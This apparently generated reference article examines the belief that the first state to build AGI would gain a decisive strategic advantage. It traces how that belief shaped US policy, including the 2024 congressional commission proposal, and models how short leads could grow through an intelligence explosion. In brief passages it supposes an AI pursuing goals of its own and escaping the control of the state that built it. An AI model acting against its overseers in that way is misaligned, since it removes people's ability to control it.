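# The belief that AI will give one state a decisive advantage, and how it drives states to race

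## What a decisive strategic advantage is and why states might race for one

Some strategists, technology executives and government officials believe that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could permanently dominate every other state militarily and economically. This belief has spread most in the United States, where those who hold it usually name China as the rival. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Critics doubt that AGI would give a state such an advantage. They also worry that governments that believe it would might neglect safety to go faster, or attack a rival that seems about to get there first.

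### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most or all cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Some definitions require more. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), requires the system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The RAND analyst Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), adds that it must be able to improve itself. Enthusiasts expect explosive growth soon after AGI arrives because of this ability, so anyone who leaves it out of the definition and predicts such growth still has to show that AGI would have it.

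Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, objects that a phrase like "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is a placeholder that defines nothing. He argues that useful discussion of policy becomes impossible if people can credit the machine with any power that physics allows. He prefers to ask what it could not do. For instance, he says it could not predict the direction of an attack if a general chose it by tossing coins in private, at least until the order went out.

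The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant technological and other superiority great enough to achieve "complete world domination", but he didn't specify how long it must last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to hold that position indefinitely. Duration matters because a government that expects to catch up in a few years has less reason to do something desperate now. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction. A state that could destroy its enemies but would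 itself be destroyed in retaliation does not have a decisive advantage over them.

People who want the United States to race rarely use Bostrom's term. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the idea, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority". Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats these phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's. That seems hasty in Amodei's case, since a state can have robust military superiority and still be far from domination.

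Two weaker kinds of advantage are easy to confuse with the decisive kind. A first-mover advantage is whatever the first to build a technology gains over the second, and it may be small or brief. Fearon's example is Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer the territory of Nagorno-Karabakh. That was a real gain, but it was a gain of territory in one local war. Ordinary military superiority can be large and lasting and still fail to settle a conflict. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Vietnam is the cleanest case: the United States was stronger by almost any measure and could not save the government it backed. (Iraq fits less well, since American forces overthrew its government within weeks.)

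No state has ever held a decisive advantage over the whole world, so examples have to come from smaller conflicts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a passage in which Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a state that alone possesses superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison conveys the size of the gap they have in mind, but it somewhat overstates the role of technology, because Cortés also had thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed a great many of his opponents.

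### The argument for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing, but they first set out the case for it. They say a state races to AGI when the goal of getting there first drives most of its decisions about advanced AI. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. The case for racing is based on national self-interest and leaves aside whether the world would be better off. It rests on four assumptions.

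Advocates assume that AGI is feasible soon. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimates have moved earlier since. If AGI were far away, a government would have little reason to sacrifice safety to be in the lead today. Mateusz adds that the longer the work takes, the more the winner will depend on chance events.

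People who favour racing to AGI assume that a state will gain a decisive strategic advantage if it controls AGI while its competitors do not. They expect AGI to automate most or all work, and large groups of AGI systems to then speed up economic and technological progress. A state with an overwhelming economic and technological lead could turn it into military superiority. The assumption could fail if the AI pursued goals of its own, because the state would then not control it, or if competitors' spies stole the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the advantage may depend on how far a state is ahead of its rivals, rather than on reaching a particular level of capability. An AI thirty steps along in development might allow its owner to dominate a rival at step fifteen, but not one at step twenty-nine.

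Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that without a decisive advantage there is no race in the strict sense, because a race needs a finish line. Nobody speaks of a "GDP race", because no level of national income ends the contest, and the two can find nothing other than a decisive advantage that would end a contest over AI. Losing would also be much less frightening, since the winner could not dominate the other nations, at least if they acted jointly, and they might catch up in time. Whether to call it a race is partly a choice of words. The United States and the Soviet Union had what everyone called an arms race, with no finish line of this kind, and a government may well hurry for smaller gains. But the strict usage identifies what makes extraordinary risks look reasonable, which is a prize that only one side can win, and only once. Without such a prize, coming second is harmful but survivable,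 and there is much less excuse for cutting corners on safety.

Advocates also assume that a nation's security and prosperity depend heavily on who holds the advantage. Americans who make the argument mostly fear that an authoritarian state would use it to dominate the world and entrench control over populations. Officials in Beijing can reason the same way about Washington. Patell and Guest use "trampling" for the extreme case, in which the dominant state undermines another country's survival. If governments could rely on the winner to leave them alone, they could let it win and avoid the dangers of hurrying, but few would trust it to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not challenge the assumption that so much depends on who wins.

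The remaining assumption is that some rival is already racing, or is likely to. If none is, the urgency disappears. Writing in July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers let anyone download their leading models. A state can make this assumption true, unlike the others. A government that begins to race gives its rival a reason to begin, and can then point to the rival's efforts as proof that it was right. Advocates tend to see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

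Even together, the four assumptions do not show that racing is wise. Mateusz distinguishes three claims. The first is that a decisive form of AI is possible, the second is that the United States could build one soon enough to justify the effort, and the third is that trying is still its best option once other countries react. Advocates tend to argue only for the third and leave the other two as background. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant the four assumptions in the first half of their case and still argue that racing has serious downsides, including a greater risk of nuclear war and of losing control of the AI.

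### The security dilemma and the secure second strike

Much of the debate draws on older thinking about war between states. Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the best-known account of the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Those states respond in kind, the first state sees its fears confirmed, and countries whose aims are compatible can end up in competition and even at war. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* discusses this process under Jervis's name for it, the "spiral model". Jervis thought the dilemma milder where defence has the advantage over attack, and where states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to make this harder to tell. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observe that its civilian and military uses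 are often functionally identical, so an outsider cannot easily tell what a data centre is for. Analysts disagree about whether AI would favour attack or defence. Fearon guesses that AGI would help defenders on the battlefield, while others expect it to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. Jervis also argued that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm. If a rival gained a decisive advantage, that harm would be about as great as it could be, which helps explain why Rendall and colleagues think the mere possibility of such an advantage could set off an intense security dilemma and an arms race.

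A secure second strike is the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear reply. If both sides' weapons can survive a first strike, neither side can gain by launching one. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction, and Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, writes that it has limited conflict between great powers since the late 1950s. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) explains that second-strike forces rely heavily on submarines because they are hard to find. Fearon points out that North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence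 is a key check on what even states with very powerful technology can impose on others. To dominate a nuclear power, a state would therefore have to destroy its rival's weapons before launch or intercept practically all of them in flight.

### The claim and the belief

Leaders may act on the belief that AGI would confer a decisive advantage even if it would not. Mueller argues that what decision-makers expect from reaching AGI first matters more for the stability of relations between states than its real implications. The editors of the volume by Kreps and colleagues conclude that belief in new capabilities can destabilise as much as the capabilities themselves. In their example, a disarming nuclear strike may be technically infeasible, but a government that fears its rival is about to master it could still attack to prevent that.

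In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked whether a race to AGI would leave room for many winners, and noted that "beliefs matter". Patell and Guest have since examined these beliefs in more detail. They consider it far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible, and they list what a rival government might be unsure of: whether such an advantage can exist, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use it to trample others. They find some hope in this, since a government with doubts needs less reassurance than one that is certain of its fate. But when the feared outcome is the end of the state, even a government with doubts may find a modest probability enough to justify drastic steps.

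Leaders can overestimate or underestimate what AI will do. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes "hype periods", when people overestimate a technology's effectiveness, and later "trust gaps", when they underestimate it. He is writing about specific military uses of AI, not AGI, but leaders could plausibly misjudge AGI in both ways too. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it but also less careful to keep control of it. When Pruet and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, interviewed senior national security figures, none expressed confidence that they could predict how AI would affect relations between states.

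Mueller offers an argument rather than measurements, so evidence that the belief moves governments has to come from what officials have said and paid for, and from earlier weapons that people thought would be decisive. If he is right, refuting the claim would not be enough to stop a race. Leaders would have to accept the refutation, and each side would have to believe that the other had accepted it.

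### From a lead to a war

Amadori and colleagues call the reasoning of those who expect one winner the "dominance doctrine", and they break it into steps. First, one state's best AI is ahead of another's by some length of time, called the lead. AI systems then take over AI research and build better systems, which do the research faster still, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. The capability gap, meaning the difference in what the two states' AI can do at a given moment, can now grow even if the lead stays at six months, because more progress happens in six months than before. The leading state uses the gap to gain power, through weapons and defences that overcome nuclear deterrence or through economic growth that no other state can match. Finally, it uses that power to shut down its rivals' AI programmes, which makes its position permanent. The reasoning fails if the gap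 never widens, or if the leader cannot turn it into domination.

The belief has consequences even before any state gains a decisive advantage. Leaders who expect the first state to win everything may cut safety testing to move faster. Their armed forces may put autonomous systems into operational use before anyone has good grounds to trust them. Horowitz expects nuclear-armed states to take more dangerous risks of this kind with AI in their nuclear forces when they are less confident in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A rival that sees these preparations may speed up too. If it expects to lose, it may turn to sabotage or to preventive attack, which is meant to stop an opponent from gaining an advantage. Mueller regards preventive attack as the most relevant route from an AGI race to war. He also sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in this case than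 in others, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous.

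## How the claim entered American policy

Bostrom wrote about the first project to reach superintelligence, and he did not assume that a government would run it. Over the following decade, researchers who feared AI catastrophes and officials who feared China turned his idea into a claim about the United States and China. In November 2024, a proposal based on that claim was the first in a list of recommendations to the United States Congress.

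### From Bostrom's book to the Biden administration

Paul Triolo, a consultant who studies Chinese technology policy, traces the claim's entry into American policy partly to "compute governance", the proposal that governments control AI by controlling the chips that train and run it. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he suggests that some of these ideas came indirectly from Bostrom's early papers on the strategic effects of openness in AI research. He also points to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, in which Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others treated computing power as a key factor. These researchers worried at first about misuse by anyone. Triolo says the worry narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to China, an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or gain unspecified advantages if it reached AGI first.

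Defence officials and their advisers had come to the claim through concern about China. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Lu dates American fears of losing a race to that year. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared. It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

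Jason Matheny researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, before working at Schmidt's commission. Lu, drawing on a report in Wired, says that Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan did much to bring about the export controls. Chhabra and Buchanan both became technology advisers in the Biden White House. The three had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and at the White House science office. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, helped fund CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

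In October 2022 the administration cut China off from the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them. After ChatGPT came out the next month, Lu writes, three ideas spread together in Washington: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Triolo says this belief guided the officials who were trying to speed up American AI and slow down China's.

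The belief probably influenced later decisions more than the first one. By Lu's own account, officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release, when the first controls were already in force. Triolo notes that the government publicly justified the controls by citing military uses, such as supercomputers that model weapons. An official could support the controls for that reason without knowing Bostrom's argument.

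### Aschenbrenner's essay

Aschenbrenner gave the government much more specific advice than Bostrom had. *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that superintelligence would soon follow, and that a lead of even months could then be decisive. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to help the leading laboratories guard their models and methods against Chinese spies as closely as it guards military secrets. He also called for companies to build about a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy infrastructure, and to build it in the United States rather than in the Middle East.

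He thought Washington would eventually have to take charge, and predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected it to resemble the Pentagon's dealings with contractors such as Lockheed Martin rather than outright nationalisation. He also argued that this was the right course, so critics who think such a project unwise still have to answer his claim that it is coming anyway.

His claim about China was also a forecast. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so. He also wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", a phrase Lu quotes.

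Lu describes the essay as widely read, but it's harder to show that it changed any decision. The Commission's proposal came five months later and resembles a shorter version of what Aschenbrenner had predicted, including the contracts with private companies. But Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the idea to his colleagues, did not mention Aschenbrenner when Axios (2025) interviewed him about it. By then the idea had also appeared elsewhere. Amodei, for instance, published an essay later in 2024 that called for an alliance of democracies to stay ahead in AI.

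### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report every year on what trade with China means for national security. It advises Congress but has no power to spend money or make rules. Its twelve members unanimously approved USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) and submitted it on November 19. Of the report's 32 recommendations, the commissioners chose ten as the most important and listed the AGI programme first. They voted on the report as a whole, so the vote does not show how strongly each of them felt about AGI.

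The Commission recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition is inconsistent, because a system that only equalled people would meet the first part, while the second part describes something close to superintelligence. The programme's managers would need to know which to build, since the second might take much longer and be far harder to control.

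The Commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and provide the money for them, though it named no sum. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to items in the AI supply chain. This is the higher of two priority ratings for defence orders, and a supplier must fill a DX order before any other. The rating brings no money with it, although the trade publication MeriTalk described it as giving AI programmes top funding and resources.

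The recommendation does not cover secrecy, how to control the finished system, or whether the state or the companies would own it. Kuiken told Axios that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch, and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry. Both did, but the companies that worked on the atomic bomb were not allowed to keep it and sell it.

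### The evidence that China was racing

The supporting chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), presents plenty of evidence that China wants to lead the world in AI. Besides the 2017 plan, it cites an estimate that China's state-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014. It also cites a CSET study of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, of which 119 were directly related to AI. The largest share of the AI contracts, 38 percent, were for autonomous vehicles.

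In the same chapter, the staff wrote that the United States led in most of the ingredients of AI, including advanced chips, computing power and models. They cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, had said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind their American peers in AI. But some analysts thought that by June the best models from Baidu and Zhipu had matched GPT-4 by certain measures.

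None of this is evidence about AGI, a term that the Commission used only in its recommendation. A government can want the world's largest AI industry, and buy AI for its armed forces, without trying to build a machine that outdoes people at everything. The staff described earlier Chinese crash programmes, including Project 596, which produced an atomic bomb in 1964, but they didn't use them to argue that China was capable of a similar effort for AGI. Even that argument would not have shown that China had decided to race.

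Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was also an adviser to the head of the defence software company Palantir, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He reasoned that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. This is reasonable as history, but it supports only a first-mover advantage and is not evidence of what China was doing in 2024. Critics correctly answered that the report did not support his statement about China. They also found technical errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and to OpenAI as a "model". These errors matter less, but they raise doubts about whether AI specialists had checked the chapter.

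Kuiken made a stronger claim than Helberg about the stakes. He said at a hearing that if China reached AGI first, the United States would probably be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). This is close to Bostrom's idea of a decisive advantage, because a country at a perpetual disadvantage could never catch up.

Kuiken also had a better argument for acting without proof. He told Axios that he had advised his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they thought. Two months after the report came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans by releasing R1, a model close to the American frontier. But R1 was a private company's language model, and its release did not show whether the Chinese state had an AGI programme.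 Kuiken's argument also has a weakness as a guide to policy, because no evidence could count against it. If intelligence agencies found no sign that China was racing, he could reply that they had missed it.

When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. His reply did not address whether either government could control AGI.

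### What became of the proposal

Congress has not created the programme. In February 2025 Axios reported that legislators were largely occupied with reconciliation, the budget procedure Republicans were using to pass much of President Trump's agenda. The Commission itself soon gave priority to other things. It made 28 recommendations in its 2025 report, by the count of the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The top recommendation was a new agency that would combine export controls and sanctions, according to Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The Commission also proposed a large initiative in quantum technology. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the Commission's claim that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will control the encryption of the digital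 economy. The second of the key recommendations concerned competition in advanced technologies, including AI, but the Commission put it in a classified annex, so outsiders can't be sure that it dropped the AGI programme altogether.

The Commission's analysis, at least in public, moved away from a single breakthrough. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by one of its analysts, repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but described China as following a different theory, in which a country wins at AI by using it everywhere and improving it with the resulting data. Luong left open whether China prefers this approach or has adopted it because it lacks chips. In either case, an American crash programme for AGI would do little about the advantage that worried her most, the data that Chinese factories and robots generate.

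Kuiken's priorities seem to have moved the same way. In August 2026, by then the Commission's vice chair, he called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters story. The topics the Commission lists for its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include the uses of data and the AI "tech stack", the layers of chips, software and services that AI runs on. The report came out on November 18 with 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summed up its focus as AI, chips and data security.

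That month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners raised a similar concern in a joint report on Chinese AI models. They warned that American businesses were already using these models widely, much as small telephone carriers had once bought cheap equipment from Huawei. Their first recommendation was to build an American alternative. They worried that the country would come to depend on a rival's cheap products, a serious problem but a much more ordinary one than permanent subjugation.

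Federal AI programmes have invoked the Manhattan Project more than they have copied its methods. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The department was to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and use them to train AI for research. The order aimed to speed up science, and it depended on money that Congress would have to provide. A few months earlier the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. For comparison, Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google alone invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025.

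Most of the money is thus private, and private companies control the most advanced models. The leading American companies keep their models' inner workings secret, but mainly to protect a product they sell to the public. So far the government has acted as a large customer and expressed strong opinions about the industry. A president could change this quickly by taking control of the laboratories, as Aschenbrenner expected.

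### The Action Plan and Trump's slogan

The language of racing had more influence on policy than the programme did. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It then says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

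This is a different prize from the one Aschenbrenner had in mind. As Lu describes the plan in Transformer, the administration meant to achieve dominance by getting as much of the world as possible to adopt American technology. To do this, it would remove regulations, speed up data centre construction and buy more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". A contest for market share has no end point, so it isn't a race by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's strict definition.

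Policy depends heavily on which prize officials have in mind. Selling advanced chips to China is reckless if the first state to reach AGI wins everything, but it may help if the winner is the country whose technology everyone uses. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Nvidia, which makes the chips, agreed with him, while Anthropic wanted tighter controls, and both companies could claim to be helping the United States win.

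In September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote from a report in The New York Times. He added that the United States was leading China and would keep leading. The slogan doesn't specify what winning AI consists of or what the winner gets, so officials who disagree about AGI can all repeat it. It sounds like a statement of the belief in a decisive advantage, and Trump may have meant it that way.

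Foreigners have no reason to read such words narrowly. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there told her that its first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

### Commercial interest and sincere belief

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim argue in *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper, that the technology industry is largely responsible for the idea of a race. They say companies have used the idea to promote a broad agenda that includes export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Lu's article in Transformer draws on the paper.

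There is a good deal of evidence that companies used the claim when it suited them. In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later decided that it was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate because of a scandal over his company's handling of personal data, warned that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the government asked for comments on the coming Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal it made.

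Some of the people who spread the claim also stood to gain from it. Helberg advised the chief executive of Palantir, which won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, data centres and energy companies and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. But someone who really expected AGI by 2027 would make the same investments, so the fund is poor evidence that he didn't believe what he wrote.

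It is harder to show that lobbying convinced officials. Companies use arguments they expect to work, and they may have talked about China because Washington was already afraid of it. Samm Sacks told Lu it was an "open secret" in the capital that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. If so, the industry was exploiting a fear at least as much as creating one. Lu accepts that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns.

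The export controls are the best evidence that officials in the Biden administration were sincere. Triolo, who opposes the controls, estimates in The Cairo Review that they disrupted business for Nvidia, Intel, AMD and many other companies at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. An administration that was only doing the industry's bidding would hardly have chosen that policy. What officials said in private points the same way. After background conversations with Biden's senior advisers, Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every one of them had come back to China, and that the administration had calculated its every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. Much of the intellectual case came from CSET and RAND, whose backers at Open Philanthropy were worried about catastrophe rather than looking for customers. The separation from industry was not complete, since the foundation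 had given OpenAI $30 million and had close links to Anthropic. (Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of Transformer, as Lu discloses.)

Fear of a stronger Chinese army may have been enough to motivate many of Biden's officials, so none of this proves that they expected a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense.

The commercial explanation is more persuasive for the Trump administration. Several of its leading AI officials came from technology investment or from companies that sell AI, and they have used the race mainly to argue for things the industry wants, above all less regulation and faster construction. Krishnan and others who share his view deny that AGI is imminent, so they can't be acting on a belief that it is. They may still sincerely think that the country whose technology spreads furthest will be the most powerful. Kuiken seems to believe that the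 first state to reach AGI would have a lasting advantage, but his Commission persuaded nobody in Congress to fund its proposal.

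## How a lead of months could become a lead of years

In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner called it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. In that case, a few months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI far beyond it. Without an explosion, a state six months behind has AI about as good as its rival had six months ago, which is a disadvantage but hardly a threat to its survival.

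Anthropic once made a bolder prediction in a pitch deck, telling investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those models now exist and their makers have not left everyone else behind, but the prediction was mostly about later years.

### The arithmetic of a short lead

A lead can start to grow once AI does enough of the research to speed it up substantially, a point many writers call take-off. Suppose one state reaches take-off at the start of January and its rival at the start of July, and the rival's researchers work at the ordinary human pace until then. If AI has doubled the leader's research speed, the leader makes 12 months of ordinary progress in those six months. If AI has multiplied it by ten, the leader makes five years of progress. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics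 of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that even a plain speed-up of this kind could be dangerous, since a tenfold one produces a decade's worth of human research every year.

Now suppose the rival steals the leader's model at the start of June. The rival gets everything the leader built in the first five months and lacks only the leader's work from June. The leader is working at ten times the ordinary speed, so that month's work would otherwise take ten months.

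| Leader's research speed | Gap after six months | Gap if the rival stole the model after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 months | 1 month |
| Doubled | 12 months | 2 months |
| Ten times | 60 months | 10 months |

The gaps are given in months of ordinary progress because there is no agreed unit of AI capability. Ord's example is chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly by the usual rating system but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The last column assumes that the rival leaves the stolen model idle for a month. If the rival had enough chips to put the model to work on research immediately, the gap would be even smaller.

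The gap is roughly the lead multiplied by the leader's pace. If both states work at ten times the ordinary speed after July, the gap stays at 60 months, and the rival reaches each new level six months after the leader did. Believers in the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe them, think the gap could only grow, and ever faster. That follows only if the leader's pace keeps rising. If the leader runs into a limit, the rival catches up six months later, unless the leader has used those six months to stop it.

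The lead itself, unlike the gap, grows to years only if the rival fails to take off. In the tenfold case, a rival that stayed at the ordinary pace would need five years from July to match what the leader had by that month. The example overstates the gap for a rival that already gets some help from AI. If AI made the rival's researchers 1.5 times as fast from January, they would reach take-off in four months rather than six, and the tenfold gap would be 40 months.

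### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every kind of intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply that even such a machine might not cause one, because each discovery may make the next one harder, or the work may run short of something that intelligence can't supply.

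Economists often model the loop with the equation dA/dt = kA^r. Here A is the AI's capability or efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, and if r is less than 1, it grows more slowly. If r is greater than 1, A approaches infinity at a definite date. This last case would best support the belief in a runaway lead, because just before that date even a one-day lead would mean an enormous gap in capability or efficiency.

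Ord thinks it is much less likely than the equation suggests. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to build its successor before the successor can build anything. He calls the time this takes the generation time. In a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that computer speed reaches infinity after four years. But if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and speed never reaches infinity, no matter how much each round adds.

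Some rounds of improvement can take only seconds, as when an AI rewrites the software around itself, though Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Improving the main phase of a model's training takes months, and inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten all of these times considerably, but probably not to zero. Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would speed up for a while, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. He lists several limits that progress could reach well before the limits of intelligence, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data.

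For two competing states, the gap would therefore widen while the leader was speeding up, hold roughly steady at the new pace, and close as the leader levelled off. The leader's advantage would be temporary, but it could still be very large. Ord warns that AI's contribution to its own research would widen the gap with a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This happens only if a 1 percent gain in the efficiency of AI methods raises the rate of further gains by more than 1 percent. A gain affects that rate directly, because old ideas make new ones easier or harder to find, and indirectly, by making the AI that does the research more capable. In traditional industries,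 from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below the threshold.

They then estimated the loop's strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability. The loop would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on what engineers report about the help they get, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents. That suggests the loop was not sustaining itself when they published in September 2026, but they also found that it was getting stronger. The estimate is rough, and Ord's mathematics shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm an explosion or rule one out.

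A loop that falls short of the threshold could still open a large gap. In the example, the leader makes 60 months' worth of progress in half a year at ten times the ordinary speed, and that total is the same even if the speed-up fades soon afterwards.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined the company's internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as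 before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

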